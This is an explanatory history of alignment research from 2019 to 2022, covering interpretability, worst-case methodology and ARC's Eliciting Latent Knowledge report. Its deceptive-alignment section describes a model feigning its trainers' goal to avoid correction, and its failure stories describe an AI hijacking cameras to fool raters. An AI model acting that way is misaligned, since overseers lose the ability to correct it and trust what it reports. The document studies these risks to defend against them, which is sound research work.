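# Worst-case guarantees and empirical interpretability in AI alignment research, 2019–2022

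## Interpretability and the groups that judged it, 2019–2022

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained AI model, looks like an obvious tool for alignment, since a model can behave well for bad reasons. Empirical interpretability means learning how trained networks work by examining and experimenting on existing ones. Between 2019 and 2022, two small, influential groups, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), judged that empirical interpretability could not by itself make advanced AI safe. Much of the disagreement is over a worst-case standard, which requires an alignment method to work in every plausible case, so one plausible story of failure rules it out.

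### Weights, activations and a car detector

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. An image classifier takes in the colour values of a picture's pixels and puts out a score for each label, such as "beagle" or "sports car". Between the two lie layers of small units, which researchers call neurons. Each neuron takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and, in a common design, replaces a negative total with zero:

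$a_j = \max(0, \sum_i w_{ij} a_i + b_j)$

Here $a_i$ is the output of neuron $i$ in the earlier layer, $w_{ij}$ is the weight on its connection to neuron $j$, and $b_j$ is a constant. The outputs, called activations, change with every picture, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

Developers set the weights by training rather than by hand. They choose a measure of error, start from random numbers and run gradient descent, an algorithm that repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to lower the error. The resulting weights score well, but developers don't learn why from the training. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy example in which an agent learns to reach the door in a series of mazes, and every door happens to be red. The agent gets a perfect score and produces the same training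 record whether it has learned to go to doors or to red things. The difference appears only when someone puts the agent in a maze with a blue door.

Testing helps only with the failures that somebody thinks to test for. Chris Olah, who led OpenAI's interpretability group, the Clarity team, gave this as a reason for looking inside neural networks in a 2021 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. Olah compared neurons to the variables in a computer program and weights to its code, which a reader can't follow without knowing what the variables store. Researchers therefore have to understand the neurons first and then the weights between them. Olah called these two steps "not at all easy" in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*. For the first step, researchers collect the pictures that activate a neuron most and also generate an artificial picture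 that activates it as strongly as possible. Everything in the artificial picture is there to activate the neuron, which separates cause from correlation. Working out a network's actual computations in this way is called mechanistic interpretability.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to InceptionV1, a vision network with roughly 10,000 neurons. One neuron in a middle-to-late layer responds to cars. Its inputs include features for windows and wheels, and the weights favour windows at the top of the neuron's patch of the image and wheels at the bottom. A person can state this procedure and check it. Olah and colleagues call a group of linked features like this a circuit.

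The next layer has no clean car detector. The network spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs, an arrangement the team named superposition. They guessed that this saves neurons and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same picture. But it makes the network much harder for researchers to interpret, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

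The best-tested of these readings concerns a family of neurons that respond to curves. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), the team set the weights of an artificial version by hand, using the procedure they had read off the network, and the handmade neurons responded to test curves much as the originals did. This is very strong evidence that they understood that piece of the network, but the piece was small. Olah told 80,000 Hours that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters (weights and constants), at a time when the largest language models had hundreds of billions.

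### Five organisations

MIRI, the oldest of the groups, turned to alignment around 2003. From 2013 it concentrated on mathematical questions about what it means for a reasoning agent to be part of the world it reasons about. It began a second programme in 2017. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) describes a search for new foundations for optimisation, "designed for transparency and alignability from the get-go", to replace gradient descent. MIRI expected that an advanced system built on principles like those of its day would be "too opaque to align in practice", and doubted that anyone could make such a system transparent afterwards.

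In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Nate Soares, then executive director, wrote that the programme had "largely failed", and could not tell whether the cause was the execution, the theory or the difficulty of the subject. The leadership remained pessimistic about most of the alternatives too. MIRI kept much of this research private, so it is hard for outsiders to learn from its failure.

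OpenAI's Clarity team produced the Circuits work. Olah left OpenAI in December 2020 and helped start Anthropic at the beginning of 2021 to study and build large AI models. Anthropic (2021) said it wanted systems that were "steerable, interpretable, and robust". Its interpretability researchers moved from vision to text, and by its second funding round the company had reported progress in reverse engineering small language models.

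Paul Christiano, who had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Christiano (2021), in *Announcing the alignment research center*, described it as a non-profit devoted to aligning what AI systems are trying to do. Its research was theoretical. One person would propose an algorithm, and another would look for a case in which it would fail. At the end of that year, Christiano and Xu (2021) said in *ARC is hiring!* that they wanted strategies that would keep working regardless of "how ML models end up working internally". This aim largely explains ARC's attitude to interpretability, because a discovery about the inside of one vision model can't do much to support a strategy that has to work whatever the inside of a model looks like.

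In October 2021 Redwood Research, which had Christiano on its board, described its job as taking alignment ideas and finding out how to make them work. Its first project was to stop a story-writing language model from ever describing an injury. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used adversarial training, in which people, helped by software, looked for passages that slipped past a filter, and the researchers trained the filter on what they found. Redwood's staff did not expect this process to carry over to superhuman systems, but they wanted a baseline before trying cleverer methods. The project shows that researchers could pursue worst-case performance through experiments and not only through theory.

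### The case for interpretability in November 2019

The fullest early argument that looking inside networks would help with safety came from an unexpected source, Evan Hubinger, who was first author of the paper with the red doors and a researcher at MIRI by 2020. Hubinger talked at length with Olah and wrote up their conversations in Hubinger (2019), *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities.) Hubinger gives four routes by which this work could improve safety, in Olah's order of importance.

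In auditing, the first route, developers use every tool they have to check what a model has learned before they release it. If they find a dangerous proxy for the intended goal, they discard the model and try again. The Clarity team tracked its progress with an auditing game. One researcher tampers with a network, for instance so that it labels pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. Another has to diagnose the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's errors. According to Hubinger, auditing should help as long as the model isn't actively trying to deceive the tools.

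Olah also hoped that engineers who understood why their models work could design them deliberately instead of trying things until a benchmark score rises. He thought that seeing good analyses could change people's habits too, since someone who has only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not notice that a structural analysis is missing until they have seen a good one.

The third route is to reward a model for how it reached an answer as well as for the answer. Olah and co-authors had pointed out the hazard in earlier work. A model trained to look good when examined with a particular tool may learn to make that tool give misleading results.

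The last route the post describes, and the least likely in Olah's view, is microscope AI. Developers would train a model to predict data, never let it act, and extract what it had learned. A microscope version of Google Translate, for example, would give users the knowledge of language behind a translation instead of the translation itself. Olah accepted that agents, which act in the world directly, would probably outcompete such systems, and he placed most of his hope in the other routes.

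All of this needs interpretability to keep working as models grow, and Olah knew that many in AI safety doubted that it could. The goal was something like turning a network back into readable code, perhaps as long as the Linux operating system kernel, but faithful to the original. Olah expected very simple models to be easy to read and somewhat larger ones to be confusing, because they lack the capacity to form the concepts they need. He expected stronger models to get clearer again until about human level, after which their concepts would become crisp but alien. The evidence offered for this later gain in clarity was that InceptionV1 is easier to read than AlexNet, an older and weaker vision network, which is thin support for a claim about AGI.

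Olah replied in the comments under Hubinger's post, calling the account "pretty accurate" but correcting the credit. The ideas belonged to a wider circle around *Distill*, an online journal Olah had helped found. Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen had shaped the microscope idea, and Nick Cammarata had coined the name. Olah added that not everyone in that circle shared these views on safety. Olah thought it reasonable to worry that success with vision models would not carry over to language models, planning systems or very large networks, but recalled that in 2013 nobody had expected this much progress on vision models either, so critics risked raising their standards in response to progress. Olah also admitted to being moved more by the beauty of the subject than by optimism.

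Daniel Filan, reviewing the post about a year later, thought the reasons for wanting interpretability were good. But the published Circuits work had involved people inspecting neurons and weights by hand, and Filan did not expect that to scale.

### Deceptive alignment and the two complaints

Hubinger's condition about models that deceive the tools refers to a scenario he and his colleagues named deceptive alignment. Training might produce a network that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal, and that goal might not be the one the developers had in mind. If such a model can work out that training will alter it whenever it scores badly, it has a reason to score well for now. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training because doing so serves a different goal it holds.

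Their example is a robot on a three-by-three grid. The developers reward it for reaching corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B in as many rounds as possible. Training covers the first two of five rounds, and a wrong move during training leads to a correction that permanently replaces the robot's goal with A. If the robot heads for B straight away, it gets there only once. If it pretends to share the developers' goal by going to A in both training rounds, it keeps its own goal and reaches B in the remaining three.

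The example assumes the robot fully knows these rules. More generally, "Risks from Learned Optimization" gives three conditions for deceptive alignment: the model's goal must extend beyond the next update to its weights, the model must have some grasp of what training selects for, and it must expect the threat of correction to end. The paper separates whether this could happen from whether it was likely, and in 2019 no case had been observed.

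In training, this robot behaves exactly like one whose goal really is to reach A. That is a strong reason to inspect its internals, but also a reason to doubt how much inspection will achieve. Hubinger and colleagues note that choosing models by their internals might require a searcher that is better at finding problems than the model is at hiding them. Training that searcher could create the same problem in the searcher itself.

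On this basis, MIRI and ARC made two complaints about empirical interpretability. The first concerns hidden cognition, meaning safety-relevant reasoning that a model does but that the inspection tools in use do not reveal. The second concerns ontology identification, the task of finding how the concepts in a model's picture of the world correspond to human ones. Either problem can occur without the other. The tools might reveal all of a model's safety-relevant reasoning even though it uses concepts that no human has, or they might miss reasoning that uses ordinary human concepts.

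The Circuits work bears a little on both hidden cognition and ontology. Anyone checking the layer for a car neuron would miss the car signal spread among dog neurons, so cognition can be hidden without a scheming model. The early evidence on ontology was more encouraging. The team found neurons that respond to fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other. They had not anticipated this feature, but it made sense once they saw that it helps to mark the edges of objects. Features in stronger systems may not be as easy to understand. Asked about AlphaGo Zero, a Go program far stronger than any human, Olah guessed that it must have abstractions human players lack, and hoped that people could learn them with effort.

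Olah described to 80,000 Hours three levels of success he hoped interpretability might reach, from most to least ambitious. In the first, people understand a powerful system completely. In the second, they understand one part of it well enough to tell whether the model is being manipulative. In the third, they catch some problems some of the time, which still gives developers a second chance they would not otherwise have had. The third level counts for very little under a worst-case standard, because what matters under that standard is the problem that goes undetected.

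The full arguments for both complaints appeared late in the period, after most of the Circuits work:

- **June 2019:** Hubinger and colleagues define deceptive alignment.
- **November 2019:** Hubinger publishes Olah's case for interpretability.
- **March 2020:** *Zoom In* opens the Circuits series.
- **December 2020:** MIRI gives up on its 2017 programme as its main effort.
- **January 2021:** *Curve Circuits* presents the handmade curve detectors.
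- **December 2021:** ARC publishes *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, on getting a model to report what it knows, including facts that people cannot check.
- **May 2022:** Redwood publishes its adversarial training results.
- **June 2022:** Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, publishes *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect alignment to fail. Soares follows with an essay on the "sharp left turn", a rapid gain in general capability that a system's alignment does not survive. MIRI later pointed to these two texts for the core difficulties of alignment.

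## Reasons for and against demanding worst-case guarantees

ARC's worst-case standard began as Paul Christiano's own way of working. In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) set out to prevent what he called egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He wanted a technique that didn't depend, as most do, on facts about neural networks that nobody knows for certain, such as what they learn, how they generalise and how they change as they grow. He did not expect to prove such a technique safe, and hoped at best for convincing arguments and some years in which people tried to find a plausible story of how it could fail and couldn't.

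### How the method works

Christiano alternates between proposing an algorithm for training an AI and trying to tell a plausible story in which that algorithm produces an egregiously misaligned AI. If he finds such a story, he revises the algorithm or looks for a new one. An algorithm also fails if it is uncompetitive, meaning that the resulting AI costs much more or does much less than one trained without precautions.

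One series of examples starts with an algorithm based on ordinary human feedback. An AI predicts what its cameras will show after each possible plan, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI picks plans whose videos it expects them to rate highly. In the failure story, the AI understands the world better than the raters do and finds a plan that takes control of the cameras, by steps no human would recognise, and makes them show a fiction more attractive than any real outcome. Christiano thought this failure was likely eventually but far from certain. He rejected the algorithm anyway, because nothing he knew about the world contradicted the story.

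The next proposal gives the raters AI assistants to point out consequences they would miss. This fails if the AI learns about events off camera by fitting a model to a huge amount of video, because the assistants may be unable to break that learning into steps they can do themselves. So Christiano turned to imitative generalisation, which would search only among models of the world that a person could understand. His counterexample was an AI that models everything as atoms. Such a model could predict the video without any statement about people or objects, and adding one would complicate the model without improving its predictions.

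Christiano then found a contradiction in his own story about how the proposal could fail, because a computer can't simulate every atom of a world that contains the computer. But the difficulty came back when he replaced the atoms with concepts that were less detailed though still unfamiliar to humans. When every algorithm seems to fail, he searches the stories for more contradictions of this kind, and he may add an explicit assumption about the world that rules some of the stories out. If that doesn't work, he tries to combine the stories into an argument that alignment is impossible, which he would also count as a success.

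Christiano did not expect larger models to make a worst-case argument easier. Such an argument usually needs every piece of a model's reasoning to meet a given condition. This is less likely in a bigger, messier model, even though that model is more likely to contain some neurons that people can easily understand.

### Why choose the harder target

Christiano gave three reasons why seeking worst-case guarantees might be easier than it sounds. Thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is often faster than finding out how it behaves in practice, so a researcher can evaluate ideas quickly. The algorithm also has to work in simple and extreme cases, so the researcher can spend much of their time on those. Finally, an algorithm that survives a wide range of imagined failures has a good chance of working in the future, even if nobody can predict what AI will look like or how fast it will advance.

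One commenter doubted the claim about speed, since showing that there is no plausible story in which an algorithm fails presumably requires understanding how it behaves. Christiano replied that researchers were far from an algorithm whose failures were hard to imagine, so they could iterate quickly for a while. He left open how close an algorithm that passed this test would be to one that works.

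Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25–50%, based on what he called "a soup of optimistic intuitions". In *AMA*, an online question session that spring, he said he was "at like 50-50", while most of his peers doubted it would happen but were glad he was trying. The estimate is about whether people can think of a way the strategy would fail, which is an easier test to pass than actual safety.

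Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) gave a more urgent reason for the standard in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ARC's December report. They feared that a method that works for AI at about human level might break down soon afterwards. For instance, any method that relies on AI being unable to outsmart people could fail quickly once systems pass human ability in key areas. Researchers might get no clear warning until the danger was close, and then have too little time to develop a replacement.

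The weight this argument deserves depends partly on how long that period lasts. Christiano told Filan on the podcast AXRP that he expected one to five years between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes human labour obsolete, and guessed that Yudkowsky would see a good chance of it taking only a month. Researchers would have some time to watch methods fail and fix them if the period lasted a few years, but almost none if it lasted a month, so MIRI had more reason than ARC to want the problem solved beforehand. The argument also assumes that failures will give little warning, an assumption researchers can partly test by experiment.

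### ARC's standard and MIRI's

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, commented on Christiano's post with a ladder of five attitudes, which differ in what it takes to satisfy someone that an alignment method is good enough:

1. Naive alignment: someone can tell a story about how the method works.
2. Typical-case alignment: people have tried hard to think of failures, and failure doesn't seem the most likely outcome.
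3. Worst-case alignment: people have tried hard and can't think of a plausible failure.
4. Ordinary paranoia: they can't think of any failure that is logically and physically possible.
5. Security mindset: they can also write out an argument that the method won't fail, from concrete premises that are each very likely to be true and don't use value-laden terms.

Kokotajlo placed Christiano on the third step and MIRI on the fifth, and expected many AI labs to stop at the first. Christiano saw little difference between worst-case alignment and ordinary paranoia, since a researcher's best remaining failure story becomes less and less plausible. He agreed that security mindset went further, because a researcher who has failed for long enough to find a story can ask why and try to show that there isn't one. But he expected experiments to replace more of the theory as research went further in that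 direction.

MIRI's version is older. Yudkowsky's case for it goes back to *Methodology of foreseeable difficulties*, a 2015 entry on Arbital, a website for explaining technical subjects. Many of the problems he predicted involve an AI that behaves well until its abilities cross some threshold. In some of them, the AI has formed no bad intention beforehand, so even complete transparency about its earlier thinking would reveal nothing wrong. Researchers would have to foresee these problems through theory. In one way, this is a deeper objection to interpretability than the worry about deception, because better tools wouldn't help. But the entry has a placeholder instead of examples, and it concedes that many of the problems have not been explicitly modelled.

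Yudkowsky argued in *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, last updated in 2016, that developers should be able to expect an advanced AI to stay aligned, or at least fail safely, even if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose.

MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue by Yudkowsky, makes the argument from computer security. A programmer who worries about thieves might encrypt the file of users' passwords and hide the key somewhere else. Yudkowsky calls this kind of imagining and blocking attacks ordinary paranoia. Someone with security mindset asks why the computer should store the passwords at all, and keeps only a one-way hash of each, a scrambled version that can be used to check a password but not to recover it. The system then no longer depends on the assumption that nobody can read the file. Yudkowsky wanted the whole case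 for a system's safety to rest on as few assumptions as possible, all stated as neutral facts, which would rule out an assumption like "the login system works".

The dialogue also explains why very rare failures matter. One kilobyte of input can take about $10^{2400}$ values. Suppose that $10^{100}$ of them make a system misbehave. A random input does so with probability

$10^{100} / 10^{2400} = 10^{-2300}$

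A system's failures can be so rare that testing a billion random inputs a second would not reveal one before the end of the universe, yet an intelligent attacker who understands the system may still find one.

MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* continues the conversation and claims that nobody can add robustness to a system as an afterthought. If the odds against a careless project are 1,000,000 to 1, good advice might improve them to 200,000 to 1, which is still hopeless. The example is a company that makes trading drones, but the reasoning fits MIRI's plan at the time to replace gradient descent. Christiano, by contrast, was looking for an algorithm close to standard deep learning, and told Filan that MIRI was very pessimistic about aligning anything of the kind. He was also less convinced by the comparison with security, because an operating system will face attackers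 whatever its designers do, while much of alignment consists of not creating the attacker.

### Shlegeris's distinctions

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris (2021) of Redwood Research thought that people were conflating several reasons for assuming the worst. The first he discussed was that something might be optimising against the developers. A misaligned AI that wants to get past its overseers will look for whatever they missed, so blocking only some of its strategies achieves little. He agreed with Yudkowsky on this point.

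But gradient descent isn't an adversary that selects for harmful models. If half the models that training might produce were aligned, developers would have a 50% chance of getting an aligned one. The risk at this stage depends on how common dangerous models are, not on whether any exist. Shlegeris admitted that he had confused these situations until just before writing the post. An interpretability tool that helps developers steer training away from deceptive models lowers the risk even if it works only some of the time, but a tool for catching a deceptive model that is already trying to evade it has to be much closer to perfect.

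Researchers may also make pessimistic assumptions for convenience. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, though usually nobody does, because a scheme that is secure under that assumption is also secure in milder conditions. Shlegeris gave an example from alignment, in which researchers working on one form of adversarial training assumed that they had no interpretability tools. They didn't believe this but wanted an alternative to relying on such tools, so their assumption wasn't a forecast that interpretability would fail.

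Other people concentrate on bad cases because they expect to make more difference there. Suppose the chance of success follows a logistic curve:

$p = 1 / (1 + e^{-x})$

Here $x$ is the amount of alignment progress minus the difficulty of the problem. As $x$ increases, the chance of success, $p$, rises at a rate of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 50% and about 0.01 when it is 1% or 99%. Extra progress therefore helps most when the odds are close to even, so someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely should prepare for a world that is worse than expected. By the same reasoning, a pessimist should prepare for a world that is better than expected, so the argument gave MIRI's leaders, who were pessimists, no reason to assume the worst.

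Shlegeris added that a hundred unlikely failures may together deserve attention, and that people tend to plan too optimistically. Mary Phuong suggested sorting all these reasons by whether they address when things will go badly or when researchers should focus on the worlds where they do. Christiano's method is mainly a choice about which worlds to focus on. He could reject an algorithm because of a far-fetched story without predicting that the story would come true.

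### Objections and replies

The failure stories feature networks that simulate physics or deduce conclusions from axioms, and real networks are much messier. Christiano replied that powerful models will probably take some steps of this kind, and that he had seen no alignment method that works because a model is complicated. Christiano and colleagues went further, requiring that a training method not fail on any simple model that is logically and physically possible, however unlikely. This is a good reply for a method meant to work on any network, but it has less force against interpretability, which relies on regularities that real networks happen to have. A critic can always imagine a network without those regularities, but that doesn't show how often training would produce one.

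Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who liked the general approach, asked how to tell when a story about how an algorithm could fail is compelling enough to abandon the algorithm. His example was iterated amplification, in which people and AI assistants break hard tasks into easier ones. People had asked early on how this could produce translations if the people doing the task knew only one of the languages. Shah thought the later story about off-camera events was essentially the same objection, and asked what had changed. Christiano answered that he treats a story as plausible until it is proven implausible. He had been less clear in 2016 and 2017 about what safety required, and had then spent some time on applied work.

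Shah pointed out that one can always tell a story in which the designers overlooked some circumstance and the model learned a rule that fails in it. Christiano wanted the story to explain what the model is thinking and why this leads it to kill people. He adds details until he finds a contradiction or has enough to accept the story, and he agreed that this takes discretion. Shah did not feel able to do this himself. This is a serious weakness in a standard meant to rule out alignment methods. A theorist who says an algorithm is slow on some graph can write out the graph, but nobody can write out a whole world, so two careful researchers could disagree about whether a method has failed and have no agreed way to settle it.

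Many readers thought Christiano had set himself an impossible task because any algorithm must fail under some conditions. Christiano replied that problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science surprisingly often yield either a solution or a clear explanation of why none exists. He thought a failed search would probably turn up a hard case that showed what causes misalignment. He also had a strong intuition that if a program is searching for ways to kill its author, the author has made an avoidable mistake. One commenter objected that this is the default result of optimising for almost anything. Another said that most possible bridges fall down too, yet engineers build bridges that stand. The reply was that nobody could yet sketch the AI equivalent of a bridge that stands. Christiano called feasibility one of his biggest concerns.

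Wei Dai, a programmer with a background in cryptography, said that the comparison with that field had made him much more pessimistic about alignment. Christiano thought that theorists could usually describe the weaknesses of a supposedly secure system in advance, and that people left them unfixed because they had other priorities. He acknowledged that he might become more pessimistic if he worked through cases in which experts' analyses had been wrong in subtle ways. There are many such cases among defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a network.

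Experiments may also reveal things that no theorist would have imagined. Arbital counters that observation without theory will predictably miss important classes of problem. That is a reason to do some theory, but Christiano wanted applied work to proceed in parallel with it. He gave about a 50% chance that "no big theoretical insights are forthcoming and empirical work is all that matters". Even a good algorithm would need measurements, because it matters a great deal whether alignment makes training 1.01 or 101 times as expensive. He expected investment in applied work to eventually exceed investment in theory by orders of magnitude.

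Christiano also told Filan that people searching for a model's worst behaviour in these experiments should have interpretability tools for understanding what it is thinking. If they noticed that it was checking whether any humans were watching, they could look for a case in which it thought nobody was. He considered it fairly plausible that a competent team could get a good outcome with existing methods, in which case he should be helping to apply them instead of looking for new algorithms. He expected to know by the end of 2022 whether the theoretical work was making progress, and to wind it down if it wasn't.

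## ARC's thought experiment: why reading a network may not reveal what it knows

Christiano's failure stories about hijacked cameras led to the more general problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting a model to report what it knows. A model that predicts what a camera will show may have inferred that someone will tamper with the camera, but people who see only the predicted video can't tell. Christiano and colleagues spent most of their December 2021 report proposing ways to elicit such knowledge and then finding cases where those proposals fail. Most of the proposals are about training, and only a short appendix covers mechanistic interpretability. The appendix relies on the rest of the report, because ARC thought that people who read a network directly would face the same obstacle as people who train it to answer questions.

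### The SmartVault

The running example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but can't operate the machinery well enough to stop a skilled robber, so an AI operates it. The AI's core is a predictor, a network that takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions and outputs a prediction of the video that will follow. As in Christiano's earlier example, the AI then picks actions whose predicted video people are likely to rate highly.

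Many action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge only the result. A plan that lets a robber swap the diamond for a good fake then gets the same rating as one that keeps the diamond safe. More cameras would help for a while, but ARC didn't want safety to depend on adding sensors faster than the AI finds ways around them.

The predictor can have information that the people watching the camera lack. If it correctly predicts that the camera will go on showing a diamond because a screen is in front of the lens, its calculations must take the screen into account. ARC therefore wanted to add a reporter, a part of the model that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions. The owner could ask whether the diamond is still on its pedestal and reject any plan for which the answer is no, without understanding how the plan works.

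ARC limited the problem to questions like this one, which have a plain answer that people would understand if they could see everything. A proposal fails if the reporter gives a clearly wrong answer when the model knows better. ARC had no formal definition of "knows" and relied on human judgement. It argued that this did little harm yet, because every proposal so far had failed in cases where there was little doubt about what the model knew.

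### Two reporters with the same training score

In ARC's baseline proposal, people train the reporter on easy cases, where a weak AI operates the vault, any tampering is blatant, and they can answer the questions with confidence. They then hope that it will also answer honestly in harder cases that they can't judge. Christiano and colleagues found this plausible at first sight, because the predictor already contains a model of what is happening, and translating that into human language may be the most natural way to answer.

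To construct a case in which it fails, they assumed that the predictor and the humans both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a rule for how likely each value of a variable is given the variables that point to it. Inference means using the known values of some variables to work out probabilities for the rest. The predictor takes the video so far and the actions as known, and infers everything else, including the later video. A person who has watched both parts of the video also does inference, but in a different net. The person's net might have one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack", while the predictor's might have a variable for what is at each point in space.

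ARC described two reporters that could connect these nets. The direct translator works out the human's variables from the predictor's. To locate the diamond, it finds the points in space that contain diamond and checks whether they are inside the vault. The human simulator takes only the actions and the two parts of the video from the predictor. It runs them through a copy of the human's net and reports what a person would conclude.

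If a robber has put a convincing screen in front of the camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe. But the training data contains no such case, because people labelled only situations they understood. For every training example $x$,

$T(x) = S(x) = y(x)$

where $T$ is the translator's answer, $S$ is the simulator's and $y$ is the human label. Both reporters have the same training error, so nothing in the data favours the translator. If people mislabel even a few examples, the simulator scores better, because it copies their mistakes. ARC mostly set such mistakes aside, since it could think of several ways to make them rare and the problem remained without them.

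The maze with the red doors posed a similar difficulty, but there a researcher could build another maze with a blue door and see what the agent did. In ARC's thought experiment, people can't check the answers to the test that would tell the reporters apart.

Real predictors will be messier than a Bayes net, but ARC thought that the mess would make honest reporting harder, if anything.

### Better training data

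ARC next tried to extend the labels to harder cases. In one proposal, a trusted person operates the vault and tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the video. Suppose a person could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, checks those, and concludes that nobody has touched the camera. A reporter that simulates the observer now gets the answer wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

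However, a better simulator would pass, because a person could understand everything the operator did. The reporter can do the most thorough inference it can in the human net, which amounts to checking all 100 weaknesses. It will then agree with the operator whenever the predictor detects the trick. Later, the AI may find an attack that uses a fact about transistors that no human knows. The human net contains nothing about this fact, so the reporter calls the diamond safe.

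AI assistants might teach people the missing physics, and operators could then carry out and label more sophisticated tricks. ARC assumed for the sake of argument that these assistants would be honest and that the existing ideas for training them would work. It objected that people may need far more computation to reach the same knowledge as the predictor, because they learn by forming and testing ideas they understand, while the predictor learns by gradient descent. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, could easily take much less computation to train than a model that could also explain why each protein folds as it does. ARC wanted a method that adds only a little to the computation needed for training, so the teaching has to stop at some point. A reporter that simulates the best-informed human available within that limit will pass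 every test, but it will miss any tampering that depends on what people didn't have time to learn.

This counterexample is weaker than the one about the operator, because it defeats the method only for developers who can't or won't commit the resources it needs. The same objection applies to training the predictor to use human concepts. If unfamiliar concepts predict better, developers who skip this training will have the stronger AI. That is a worry when companies are racing each other, but it doesn't mean nobody could read the network.

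The third proposal uses imitative generalisation, which Christiano had already considered, to avoid the slow process of science. It searches directly for the change to the human net that lets people, with AI help, make the best predictions. If the search is as efficient as gradient descent, people end up with a net as good as the predictor's. But, as in Christiano's story about atoms, the best net may have no variable for diamonds or robbers, in which case people who adopt it can't use it to answer a question about the diamond.

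ARC did not regard this as hopeless. It imagined aliens who are simulating our universe and give us their code, along with enough computing power to run it. Working out the rules from scratch might take civilisation tens of thousands of years. But people who could watch the code run and see themselves in the output might match its parts to familiar objects within a few years, and the right match might be obvious once they found it. ARC wanted to describe how people would recognise the right match in any network they might receive. Without such a description, a search for a match that gives good answers in easy cases could find the human simulator again.

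Ontology identification is the task of finding the right match. ARC called learning this mapping the core difficulty when it announced the ELK report. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that researchers at MIRI had been interested in the problem long before they were. The ARC researchers didn't think an AI was very likely to reason purely in terms of atoms, and expected translation to be relatively easy if one did. They were much more worried about a messy mismatch, in which parts of the network's thinking don't correspond to any concept a person would recognise.

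### Penalties on the reporter

Since the answers don't separate the two reporters, ARC looked at how each reporter computes them. Developers can add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

$L = L_{\text{answers}} + \lambda R$

Here $L_{\text{answers}}$ measures the error in the reporter's answers, $R$ is a penalty on some feature of the reporter, such as its size, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. When two reporters answer equally well, training should favour the one with the lower penalty.

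A penalty on complexity looks promising. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, whereas the direct translator only has to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor. But the simulator's size depends only on the human net, while the translator may have to grow with the predictor. Some invented numbers show how this goes wrong. Suppose the simulator always costs 100 units, and the translator costs 10 units for each layer of abstraction between the predictor's concepts and human ones. With $n$ layers,

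$R_S = 100, \qquad R_T = 10n$

With four layers, the translator's penalty is 40, which is lower than the simulator's. At ten layers, both penalties are 100, so the penalty no longer helps select the translator. At eleven, the simulator's penalty is lower. More data of the same kind would not change this, since both reporters would still fit all of it.

ARC gave a more exact version using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three simple rules. The predictor tracks every cell. The humans see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and explain the changing totals with a short list of objects that move, flicker or stay still. The translator has to store the pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the objects. The simulator stores only how the objects behave, which ARC assumed would grow more slowly,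 so it is simpler than the translator if the objects are large enough.

ARC discussed a further problem with a complexity penalty in another appendix. A good predictor of a world with people in it already contains a model of people, and the reporter may be able to reuse that model. In the invented example, if reuse reduced the simulator's complexity from 100 units to 20, the penalty would stop favouring the translator at two layers. ARC concentrated on the case without reuse because it thought a solution to that case would probably have to cover both cases.

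A penalty on computing time could favor the translator for a different reason. The translator can use inference that the predictor has already done, while the simulator has to do inference in the human net for every question. The penalty works only if the simulator's inference is slow. If the training questions are easy enough, the simulator takes a fixed amount of time, and a translator that has to consult many of a predictor's $10^{13}$ variables may take longer. Harder questions might restore the translator's advantage, but neither reporter could answer some of them, such as what an encrypted message says, so those questions wouldn't help to choose between the two. ARC could not rule out that some set of questions would work, and was more hopeful about this approach than about its earlier attempts.

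ARC then considered when each reporter could answer. The predictor computes what happens to the diamond before it computes the final video, so a reporter that depends on the video is suspicious. Suppose a robber takes the diamond and leaves a fake picture in front of the camera, and the picture later rips. The translator can report the theft as soon as the predictor has computed it, but the simulator cannot answer until the predictor has computed whether a person would see the rip. ARC therefore proposed penalising reporters that rely on variables the predictor computes late.

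That fails because it is sometimes possible to know what people will believe before knowing what is true. A robber might first make sure that the camera will show a safe diamond whatever happens, and only then decide whether to steal it. Once the robber controls the camera, people are certain not to notice a theft, even though it isn't yet certain that there will be one. A reporter can save time by stopping as soon as it can show either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. If this shortcut ever helps in training, the reporter may learn it, and then it will report that the diamond is safe before the theft.

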